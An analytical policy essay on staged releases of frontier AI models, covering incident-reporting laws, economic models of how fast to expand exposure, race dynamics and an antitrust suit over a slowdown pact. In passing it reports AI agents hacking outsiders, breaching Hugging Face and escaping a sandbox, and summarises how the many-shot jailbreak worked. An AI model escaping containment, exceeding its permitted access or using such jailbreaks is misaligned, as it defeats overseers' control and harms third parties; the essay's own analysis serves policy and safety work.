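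In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries about relying on an assessor's judgement at all while the evidence stays hidden. An auditor's signature is useful in accounting because accountants broadly agree on how to check a company's books. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and they can't develop those methods from assessors' conclusions alone.

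### What the law makes companies report

California and the EU require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. A New York law will require this too from January 1, 2027.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Similar incidents | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
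| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How soon | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code, depending on the harm |
| Who else sees it | Annual summary without company names, from 2027 | Annual report by the office | No duty to publish |

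California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception by a model counts only if it materially increases such a risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception.

None of the well-known chatbot failures, such as Bing's insults and GPT-4o's flattery, would clearly have met California's definition. A fault that engineers catch in a canary release before it hurts anyone would not normally count under any of the three laws. An AI equivalent of United's 1974 near miss would not normally count either, even though a report of that near miss could have saved TWA's passengers.

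The reporting deadlines are also long compared with the stages of a launch. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. In a similar preview, a developer could discover an incident on the first day and release the model to everyone before its report to California was due. Other companies might then wait more than a year for an anonymous summary. By contrast, carmakers' crash reports to American regulators become public, though with redactions.

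### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects people. If a company publishes a working jailbreak before fixing it, attackers can use it the same day. Security researchers usually give a program's maker time to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. This works for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights are already public.

Conversations with chatbots can also be private. Removing a user's name may not hide who they are if they have described a rare illness and a divorce in a small town. A company can still publish how often a failure occurred and what caused it without publishing what anyone wrote.

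Fear of liability is a more awkward reason for companies to stay silent. When OpenAI admitted its mistake over GPT-4o, it gave useful material to any lawyer suing over the update. Other companies take the same legal risk when they admit mistakes. Legislators could keep a company's post-mortem analysis out of damages suits, somewhat as they do with crash investigators' reports, while leaving victims free to prove the facts in other ways. That would weaken some claims, so it would be worth doing only if companies had to publish in return.

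Companies may also worry that talking to competitors could break antitrust law. Chatbot subscribers have already sued several AI companies over their calls to slow AI development. Telling a rival about a jailbreak should carry much less legal risk than discussing prices or launch dates.

### Which findings could travel?

Companies can most easily share a description of the fault they found in a preview and a test that would detect it. OpenAI could give competitors a short description of what went wrong with GPT-4o and the questions that exposed it, without revealing any conversations. Companies could also publish how many users were in each stage, how long it lasted, which faults stopped it, and whether a metric or a complaint revealed them. With this information from a few dozen launches, researchers could begin to estimate how large and how long a preview needs to be.

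Organizations can report near misses as well. In August, METR (2026) described how attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. It also reported that it had searched its own evaluations for AI agents that had hacked outsiders, as OpenAI's agents had, and found no evidence of any.

Anthropic did share one lesson with other developers, about a technique called many-shot jailbreaking. Its researchers found that filling a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answered dangerous questions would often get the model to answer a real one. The technique also worked on other companies' models. Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing it in April 2024, so they had a chance to prepare. Anthropic gave up little by sharing it, because competitors could defend themselves without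 learning how Anthropic built its models. Anthropic found this jailbreak through research rather than a preview, but a company could share one found by preview users in the same way.

Outsiders have learned much less about the speed of AI research. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the main conclusions are public. Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration comes from using AI to do the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have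 crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Other developers and regulators can read these judgements but can't use the underlying evidence to look for the same signs elsewhere.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the missing information "could accelerate other AI developers", but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Publishing a recipe for faster AI research could make the race more dangerous, so it is reasonable to keep the evidence from competitors, but this doesn't justify keeping it from everyone. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Elected representatives could use that copy to check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, and other developers would learn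 nothing from it unless it leaked.

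## How fast should exposure grow?

Even if companies shared everything they learned from each stage, someone would still have to decide how many people to expose next. Two economic models of this choice lead to very different policies. In one, it is best to spread a powerful new technology over decades, while in the other, it is often best to give it to most people at once. The main difference is that harm comes to light as time passes in the first model, but only through use in the second.

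Both models imagine a "social planner", who decides who gets the technology and weighs everyone's gains and losses.

### If time alone reveals the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after discovering that it harms learning.

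Let *μ* be the planner's belief that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of *λ* per year. The belief then changes according to

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

Every year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic, by an amount that doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. In the economists' main example, the planner starts with a 20 percent belief that a disaster is coming, and *λ* is 0.05, so if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The planner's belief falls to about 13 percent after ten years without a disaster, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40.

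The planner switches a sector to the new technology once the gain outweighs the risk. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the sector's output with the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their growth rates, and *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The damage *d* is a multiple of the new technology's output, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The left side is the extra output now. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by the present value of everything the sector would then lose.

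In the example, damage ranges from one to five times output, half the sectors would be trapped, and the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year against 2 percent for the old one. Solving the condition year by year gives a first switch after about 18 years, with half the sectors switched by year 35 and all by year 43. Adoption is therefore convex, starting slowly and speeding up as the planner becomes confident.

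If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The wait is longer because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage. A permanent loss that starts at one unit a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 1/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ) units. With the example's discount rate of 4 percent, that is 71 units at the slower growth rate and 500 at the faster one. Delay sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

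These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the damage from a disaster stays fixed as the technology improves, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth leads to faster adoption. Adoption can also slow over time instead of speeding up if sectors differ in how much they gain but not in how much damage they risk. The long wait at the start comes partly from assuming that the two technologies begin equally good, so the planner initially gives up nothing by waiting. The formula breaks down when the growth rate equals the 4 percent discount rate, and 3.8 percent is very close to that. The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, but the reason for waiting is sound wherever people can't undo adoption and will know more later.

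Private firms switch sooner than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax would slow them but could not change the order in which sectors adopt, so the most dangerous sector might still go first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with little potential for harm adopt freely and the others wait until a set date. AI companies do something similar when they hold back a dangerous capability, but without setting a date.

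### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that many harms of AI will not show up until people use it. Laboratory tests can't show how misinformation will spread or how students will change their habits. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds that the case for a pause depends on somebody learning about the harms during the pause.

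Gans's model has two periods. In the first period, the planner gives the technology to a share *x* of people. Each user gains *b* per period, and if the technology is harmful, each also suffers damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner initially believes the technology is harmful with probability *μ*. If it is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability *x*, so exposing 30 percent of people gives a 30 percent chance of discovery.

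Suppose first that adoption is reversible, so the planner can withdraw the technology from everyone. The planner should then release it to everybody or to nobody. Take *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, meaning that a gain in the second period counts for 90 percent of the same gain in the first. Release brings an expected loss in the first period if *μ* exceeds 0.25. But the planner should still release to everyone as long as *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), or about 0.39, because what the planner learns in the first period outweighs the expected loss.

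If adoption is irreversible, the people in the first stage keep the technology even when it proves harmful. The planner can only protect the rest. When the planner intends to expand unless harm appears, the expected value of the release is

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*) × *x*(1 − *x*).

The first part is the expected value without any learning. The second is the value of learning, which depends on the chance of discovery, *x*, multiplied by the share of people still unexposed, 1 − *x*. This value is zero if nobody is exposed, because nothing is learned, or if everybody is, because nobody is left to protect. On its own, the second part is largest when *x* is one half.

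Setting the derivative to zero gives the best first stage:

*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μd*)/(2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)).

With the same numbers as before, the planner should start with about 99 percent of people if the prior probability of harm is 0.15, 69 percent if it is 0.20, and 50 percent if it is 0.25. Above about 0.286, the release is no longer worthwhile, and the best first stage drops from 41 percent of people to none.

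The formulas above follow from the payoffs in Gans's model, but the January 2024 draft gives different ones. At the prior belief where everyone should get the technology according to the draft, its formula gives a first stage of 157 percent. Anyone who wants to apply the result should check the version in *Economic Policy*, Gans (2025). Its abstract keeps the general conclusion that learning through use favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

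The choice between the two kinds of learning can greatly change how large the first stage should be. In the irreversible case with a prior of 0.20, the best first stage falls from 69 percent of people to zero if a laboratory has more than a 37 percent chance of finding the harm without any users.

### Why a canary can be so much smaller

No engineer would start a canary release with 69 percent of traffic, the share Gans's formula gives. That share is so high partly because his two periods count almost equally, so people left out of the first lose about half the benefits. A canary may last half an hour, and users lose almost nothing by waiting that long for a new feature. But even with a first stage that short, the formula still gives about 50 percent.

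The more important difference is the chance of discovery. Gans makes it equal to the share of people exposed, so a 1 percent stage has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the harm. Common software faults show up in far smaller samples. The usual formula for the chance of seeing at least one case gives a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off. If *k* is the number of cases that would occur if everyone had the product, the chance of discovery is approximately

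1 − e^(−*kx*).

When *k* is 100, a 1 percent stage has a 63 percent chance of discovery, and a 5 percent stage has a 99 percent chance. With this curve, the three first stages in Gans's irreversible case fall from 99, 69 and 50 percent to about 9, 5 and 5 percent.

The table applies the same method to a product with 100 million potential users and a prior belief in harm of 0.25.

| How often the harm strikes | Cases if everyone had the product | Best first stage | People in it |
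|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user in 10 million | 10 | 22% | 22 million |
| 1 user in a million | 100 | 4.6% | 4.6 million |
| 1 user in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 690,000 |
| 1 user in 100 | 1 million | 0.0014% | 1,400 |

These numbers assume that a single case is enough to prove the harm. If the company hears about only one case in ten, it needs a larger first stage. For a harm that strikes one user in a million, the best first stage rises from 4.6 to 22 percent. The numbers also assume the same average damage per user in every row, so the rarer harms are much worse for each victim. A company that expects a rare harm to be mild can use a smaller first stage or skip it.

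A 1 percent canary is therefore reasonable for a harm that affects roughly one user in 150,000, and larger than necessary for a common one. More stages would allow a smaller start, since a later stage can catch what the first one missed. Gans notes that over several periods, a pessimistic planner might begin with limited adoption and widen it after a few rounds without bad news. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments as an alternative to a pause. That advice fits the steep curve much better than it fits his model's own assumption.

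Some harms have the opposite kind of curve, because they appear only once most people use the product. If the chance of discovery is *x*², for example, exposing a tenth of people gives only a 1 percent chance of finding the harm. With a prior of 0.25, the best first stage then rises to two thirds of the population. But these harms often depend on the share of people using the product in one place. A company could learn how chatbots change a school by giving one to every student in a few schools. It would learn much less by giving them to a random 1 percent of students across the country.

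### Should the developer choose the size of the test?

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model the first stage of a release as a beta test and ask who should decide how many people take part. With *n* testers, the chance of learning something useful is (*n*/*κ*)^*a*, where *κ* is the number of testers that would make it certain and *a* is between 0 and 1. If *a* is one half, a test with 1 percent of *κ* has a 10 percent chance of success. Because the first few testers add the most to this chance, a product that is too risky for full release is still worth testing on some people, as long as the developer can withdraw it and the test has no fixed cost.

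If a test must include the whole population to give certainty, and *a* is one half, the best share of people to include is (*Λ*/2)². *Λ* is the expected later gain per person from a successful test divided by the expected loss from exposing one more person now. When the gain is a fifth of the loss, the best test includes 1 percent of the population.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a developer chooses the right test and the right release if it is liable for all the harm its product does to others and agrees with society about how likely that harm is. An optimistic developer expects to pay little, so liability deters it less. A developer that is certain its product is harmless expects to pay nothing, and releases to everyone however large the penalty. Liability also deters less when the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

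A tax on expected harm, paid before release, avoids part of this problem. But to set it correctly, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour limiting the number of testers, after which the regulator decides whether to approve or withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs to do this, because the same limit applies to optimistic and pessimistic developers.

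Their argument against relying on liability alone is convincing, since people who build a product are often sincerely optimistic about it. Their case for the regulator is weaker. The economists judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a rule that gives the regulator control comes out best almost by definition. If a regulator greatly overestimated the danger and kept useful products from people, this would count as a success in the model. The economists also assume that everybody sees the test results, but AI companies usually keep theirs private, so a mandatory test would need mandatory disclosure to work as the model predicts.

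Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, as a real example of a developer choosing to run a beta test. The example fits only partly, because the delay was also meant to reduce harm by giving the partners time to repair their software. In Gans's irreversible case with a prior of 0.25, if defenders reduced the damage from 4 to 3, the best next stage would grow from 50 to 78 percent of people.

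### Which assumption fits which harm?

| Harm | What reveals it | Can people go back? | Sensible first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and errors in ordinary use | Number of uses | Usually, by rollback | Very small and short |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Months of use by the same people | Yes, but some will suffer | Small but long |
| Students learning less | Time, with whole schools taking part | With difficulty | A few whole schools |
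| Help with cyberattacks | Expert tests, then real attackers | The company can end access but not undo attacks | Experts, then vetted defenders |
| Dangerous knowledge in published weights | Expert tests | No | None outside the laboratory until the tests are done |

Gans's assumption fits the first row if the discovery curve is steep. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is closer to the last row, where researchers can learn about a danger without giving the model to the public. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which experts can attempt themselves.

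Emotional dependence on a chatbot fits neither model. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the planner keeps learning during the first 18 years, when no sector uses the technology, but dependence can develop only once people use the chatbot. Gans's planner learns faster by adding users, which doesn't help with a harm that takes months to develop. Once the group is large enough to include several cases of dependence, the company should run the stage for longer before adding more users.

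"Irreversible" also means different things in the three models. Gans's planner can still protect everyone outside the first stage, so a partial release is useful. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the first decision is final, so a test has no value. The regulator should allow the product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and otherwise forbid it. Published weights are close to this case, because anyone in the first group can copy them for everyone else.

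### What the models leave out

All three models follow a single technology, but AI companies keep replacing theirs. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra 69 days after opening the preview of GPT-5.6. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, 69 days without a disaster would lower the planner's belief from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. That small gain in confidence would apply to the old model, and the new one might be dangerous in a way its predecessor could not have been. A planner who accounts for this would let exposure to each new model start small again, especially after a large jump in capability.

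The models also assume that people in the first stage are typical of everyone else, but the vetted partners in a preview are not. And the planner weighs harm to a bystander the same as harm to a user who chose to join. If society thinks people who never agreed to the test deserve more protection, the first stage should be smaller than the formulas imply whenever most of the harm falls on them.

Gans also points out that by the time a harm appears, every developer may have settled on the same design, leaving users with nothing safer to switch to. His equations don't include this problem. He recommends funding research into alternatives even while one design dominates the market. Such research would make adoption easier to reverse, and so allow a larger first stage.

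Finally, none of these models includes rival developers, so a planner who chooses a first stage of 5 percent gets exactly 5 percent. If one company starts at 5 percent and another releases an AI system with the same fault to everyone that week, the first company's restraint does much less to limit exposure, and its remaining stages can do little more than improve its own product.

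## When does competition cut the stages short?

A company that holds back a product while its rivals release theirs loses business, but much of the benefit of waiting goes to other people. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and got the users. Anthropic's restraint could have delayed any harm by a few months at most.

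Suppose a month-long preview has a 10 percent chance of preventing $5 billion of harm, so it is worth $500 million to the public on average. If the company expects to bear only a fifth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation, the preview is worth $100 million to the company. Without competitors, most customers would still be there a month later, so the delay might cost only $50 million in profit, and the company would run the preview. If customers can go to a rival and the delay costs $200 million, the company has a financial reason to skip the preview, although the public would still gain far more from it than the company would lose.

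### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how much safety rival teams give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

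A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each win that it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. In return, it accepts an extra risk *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

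*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

If every team's capability is public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1, so it drops almost all its precautions when a rival is close behind.

The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when *μ* is 2. At that value, dropping every precaution gives the same advantage as half the full range of capability.

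| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

A race is usually more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams know more about capabilities. But extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

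AI companies are closest to the bottom row because each knows roughly where the others stand from the models they sell and the test scores they publish. But they could still tell each other about faults. In the model, information about who is ahead raises the risk, and a description of a jailbreak reveals little about that.

The race model fits an ordinary product launch only loosely. It has one race with one winner, whereas several companies sell chatbots at once and each gets another chance within months. Skipping a preview also saves a company only a few days or weeks. The model explains why a company might cut its precautions, but the percentages in the table are not estimates for any real launch.

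### What companies and their staff have reported

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-documented early case. In January 2023, *The New York Times* described internal slides in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up its fairness reviews. On February 6, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft introduced its new Bing the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

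That April, Bloomberg cited unnamed employees and internal documents in reporting that a senior manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. The manager replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Google opened Bard through a waitlist, at first only in the United States and Britain. So there is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how much risk Google would take, but Google still began with a limited release.

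OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Three unnamed sources described pressure on the safety team to finish its tests for catastrophic risks in a week, according to *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, The Decoder's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. One of them said that managers "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", according to the *Post*'s article, reprinted in the Sun Journal. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests told the *Post* that a week had been enough, though the timing was tight. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff, as Windows Central also reports, but denied that the company had cut corners.

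In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing of new models from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) puts the number of sources at eight, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gives the same account. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers were given only a few days, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

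Both sides could be right. Software can now run tests in an afternoon that once took a team weeks, but it doesn't replace an expert who needs a month to think of a new way to misuse a model. Eight sources make the shorter schedule believable, but they are weaker evidence of its cause, because staff who run the tests may not know why their managers chose a date.

More of the evidence from 2026 is on the record. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). These people know the industry, but they were also asking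 for government action. Their statements are more about developing models than about the length of previews, and neither includes an example of a company shortening a launch because of a rival.

### Clauses about what rivals do

Some companies account for competition in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the revision also stopped treating mass manipulation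 and disinformation as a critical risk.

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

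Such clauses make sense when criminals can already get the capability elsewhere, but they also allow the least careful company to lower everyone's standards. OpenAI's condition requires it to stay more protective than its rival, though a small margin may be enough. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could be very weak too, and the remaining check is OpenAI's own judgement about the risk.

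Stelling, Murray and colleagues warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that when companies measure risk relative to competitors, their standards could weaken together over time. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

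OpenAI justified the release of GPT-6 Astra by the strength of its own safeguards and did not rely on its clause.

### When companies waited anyway

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay. On August 7, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. OpenAI confirmed in September that these precautions had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The model came out 27 days after the August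 announcement.

Anthropic was selling Fable 5 during those weeks, so OpenAI probably lost some business by delaying. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its models breached Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a senator had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security the day before OpenAI announced the delay. A company under that scrutiny has much more to lose from another incident than usual. It might not delay a release as long over a fault that nobody outside the company had noticed.

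Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. It then chose very broad safeguards for Fable 5 so that it could release that model sooner, and narrowed them afterwards. Competition may have made an early release with many false alarms more attractive than a later one with few.

Amodei claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can't judge how large the sacrifices were without knowing what Anthropic would otherwise have earned, but withholding a finished model from paying customers is a real one.

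Companies also have selfish reasons to stage a launch. Those short of computers have to ration access anyway. A bad launch can also be expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error. Amodei describes another incentive he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, by staying at the front, also induces others to race towards more powerful AI.

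These incentives work best for precautions that customers, investors or recruits can see. A company does little for its reputation by catching a slow-developing harm in a long preview, because nobody hears about the harm it prevented.

Customers can also press for shorter stages. When OpenAI first limited Astra to vetted organisations, paying ChatGPT subscribers were angry about the wait. Within hours Altman apologised and told them, "It should be quick", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Some of this anger was avoidable, because OpenAI had led subscribers to expect access. It could have announced a date for each group and explained what it was checking. Still, subscribers who notice each day of delay can't see any attack it prevents.

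### Could everyone agree to wait?

If every company had to run a preview of at least 30 days, none would fall behind its competitors by doing so. The rule would have to apply only to large jumps in capability, because the GPT-5.6 preview and Astra were 69 days apart, and a 30-day preview for each model would take up 43 percent of that time. Developers in other countries might ignore the rule, and companies would still use the models internally, where the Hugging Face breach began. A fixed minimum would also be longer than needed to find some faults and too short to find others.

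A government could instead require a company to pass tests before each stage ends. Under the US executive order of June 2026, developers can choose whether to give the government early access. Later that month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Requiring tests would work better than setting a fixed period for dangers that experts can test for. Stages would still need a minimum length to catch harms that appear only after months of ordinary use.

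Companies could also agree among themselves, and in September they seemed close to an agreement. Amodei's essay proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12.

Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

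Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a "narrow waiver" from the government. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision not to wait as evidence of intent.

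Public support for an idea is very different from a binding agreement, so the plaintiffs may have trouble proving that one existed. But a promise by all four to hold models back for 30 days would be much easier to challenge. Good intentions might not be a defense, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, which allegedly made the public less safe. The carmakers settled without admitting to the agreement.

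Critics of a waiver distrust the companies that want one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that slows everyone equally would preserve its lead. An American waiver would also leave European competition law in place, and the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver, as *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes.

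Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the lawsuit don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Huamani reports that they also don't object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune, OpenAI did so about a week after the lawsuit, when it paused training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a sandbox.

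A legal minimum is better than a private pact because it would bind companies that refused to join one, and rivals would not have to negotiate launch dates with each other. A narrow antitrust waiver for sharing faults and test methods would be easier to justify than a waiver for setting launch dates, because customers lose nothing when companies share test methods.

The politics are difficult, though. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list rivalry with China, the companies' plans to sell shares and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. OpenAI, however, postponed its share listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work. On September 29 the White House published an accord with voluntary safety commitments, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's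 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord is voluntary, it gives little protection to a company that fears losing customers to a competitor that breaks it.

### Competition or ordinary haste?

People also rush without pressure from rivals. Cloudflare sent routine settings to its whole network in seconds because the tool was convenient, and OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in two days although nothing made it urgent. Managers have targets to meet, and people who have spent a year on a product usually believe it is ready. If this kind of haste explains most short previews, an agreement between rivals would not lengthen them much.

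Launch dates alone can't show whether competition cut the stages short. OpenAI may have hurried GPT-4o to get ahead of Google's conference, or it may have had a finished model and picked the day that would attract the most attention. Shorter testing is also ambiguous unless the company publishes how many tests it ran, how many hours experts spent on them and how many serious faults the testing missed.

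A better method would be for each company to tell an outside assessor, before a launch, how long it plans each stage to last and what conditions must be met to end it. The assessor could then compare the plan with what happened. Suppose rivals launch a major model in one week out of five. If competition has no effect, about a fifth of the stages that end early should end in those weeks. If half of them do, competition is a likely cause, especially if the company had not met its own conditions. Companies may also shorten their plans from the start because they expect a rival to launch, and an assessor could learn that only from internal documents. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could ask to see the messages in which managers chose the dates.
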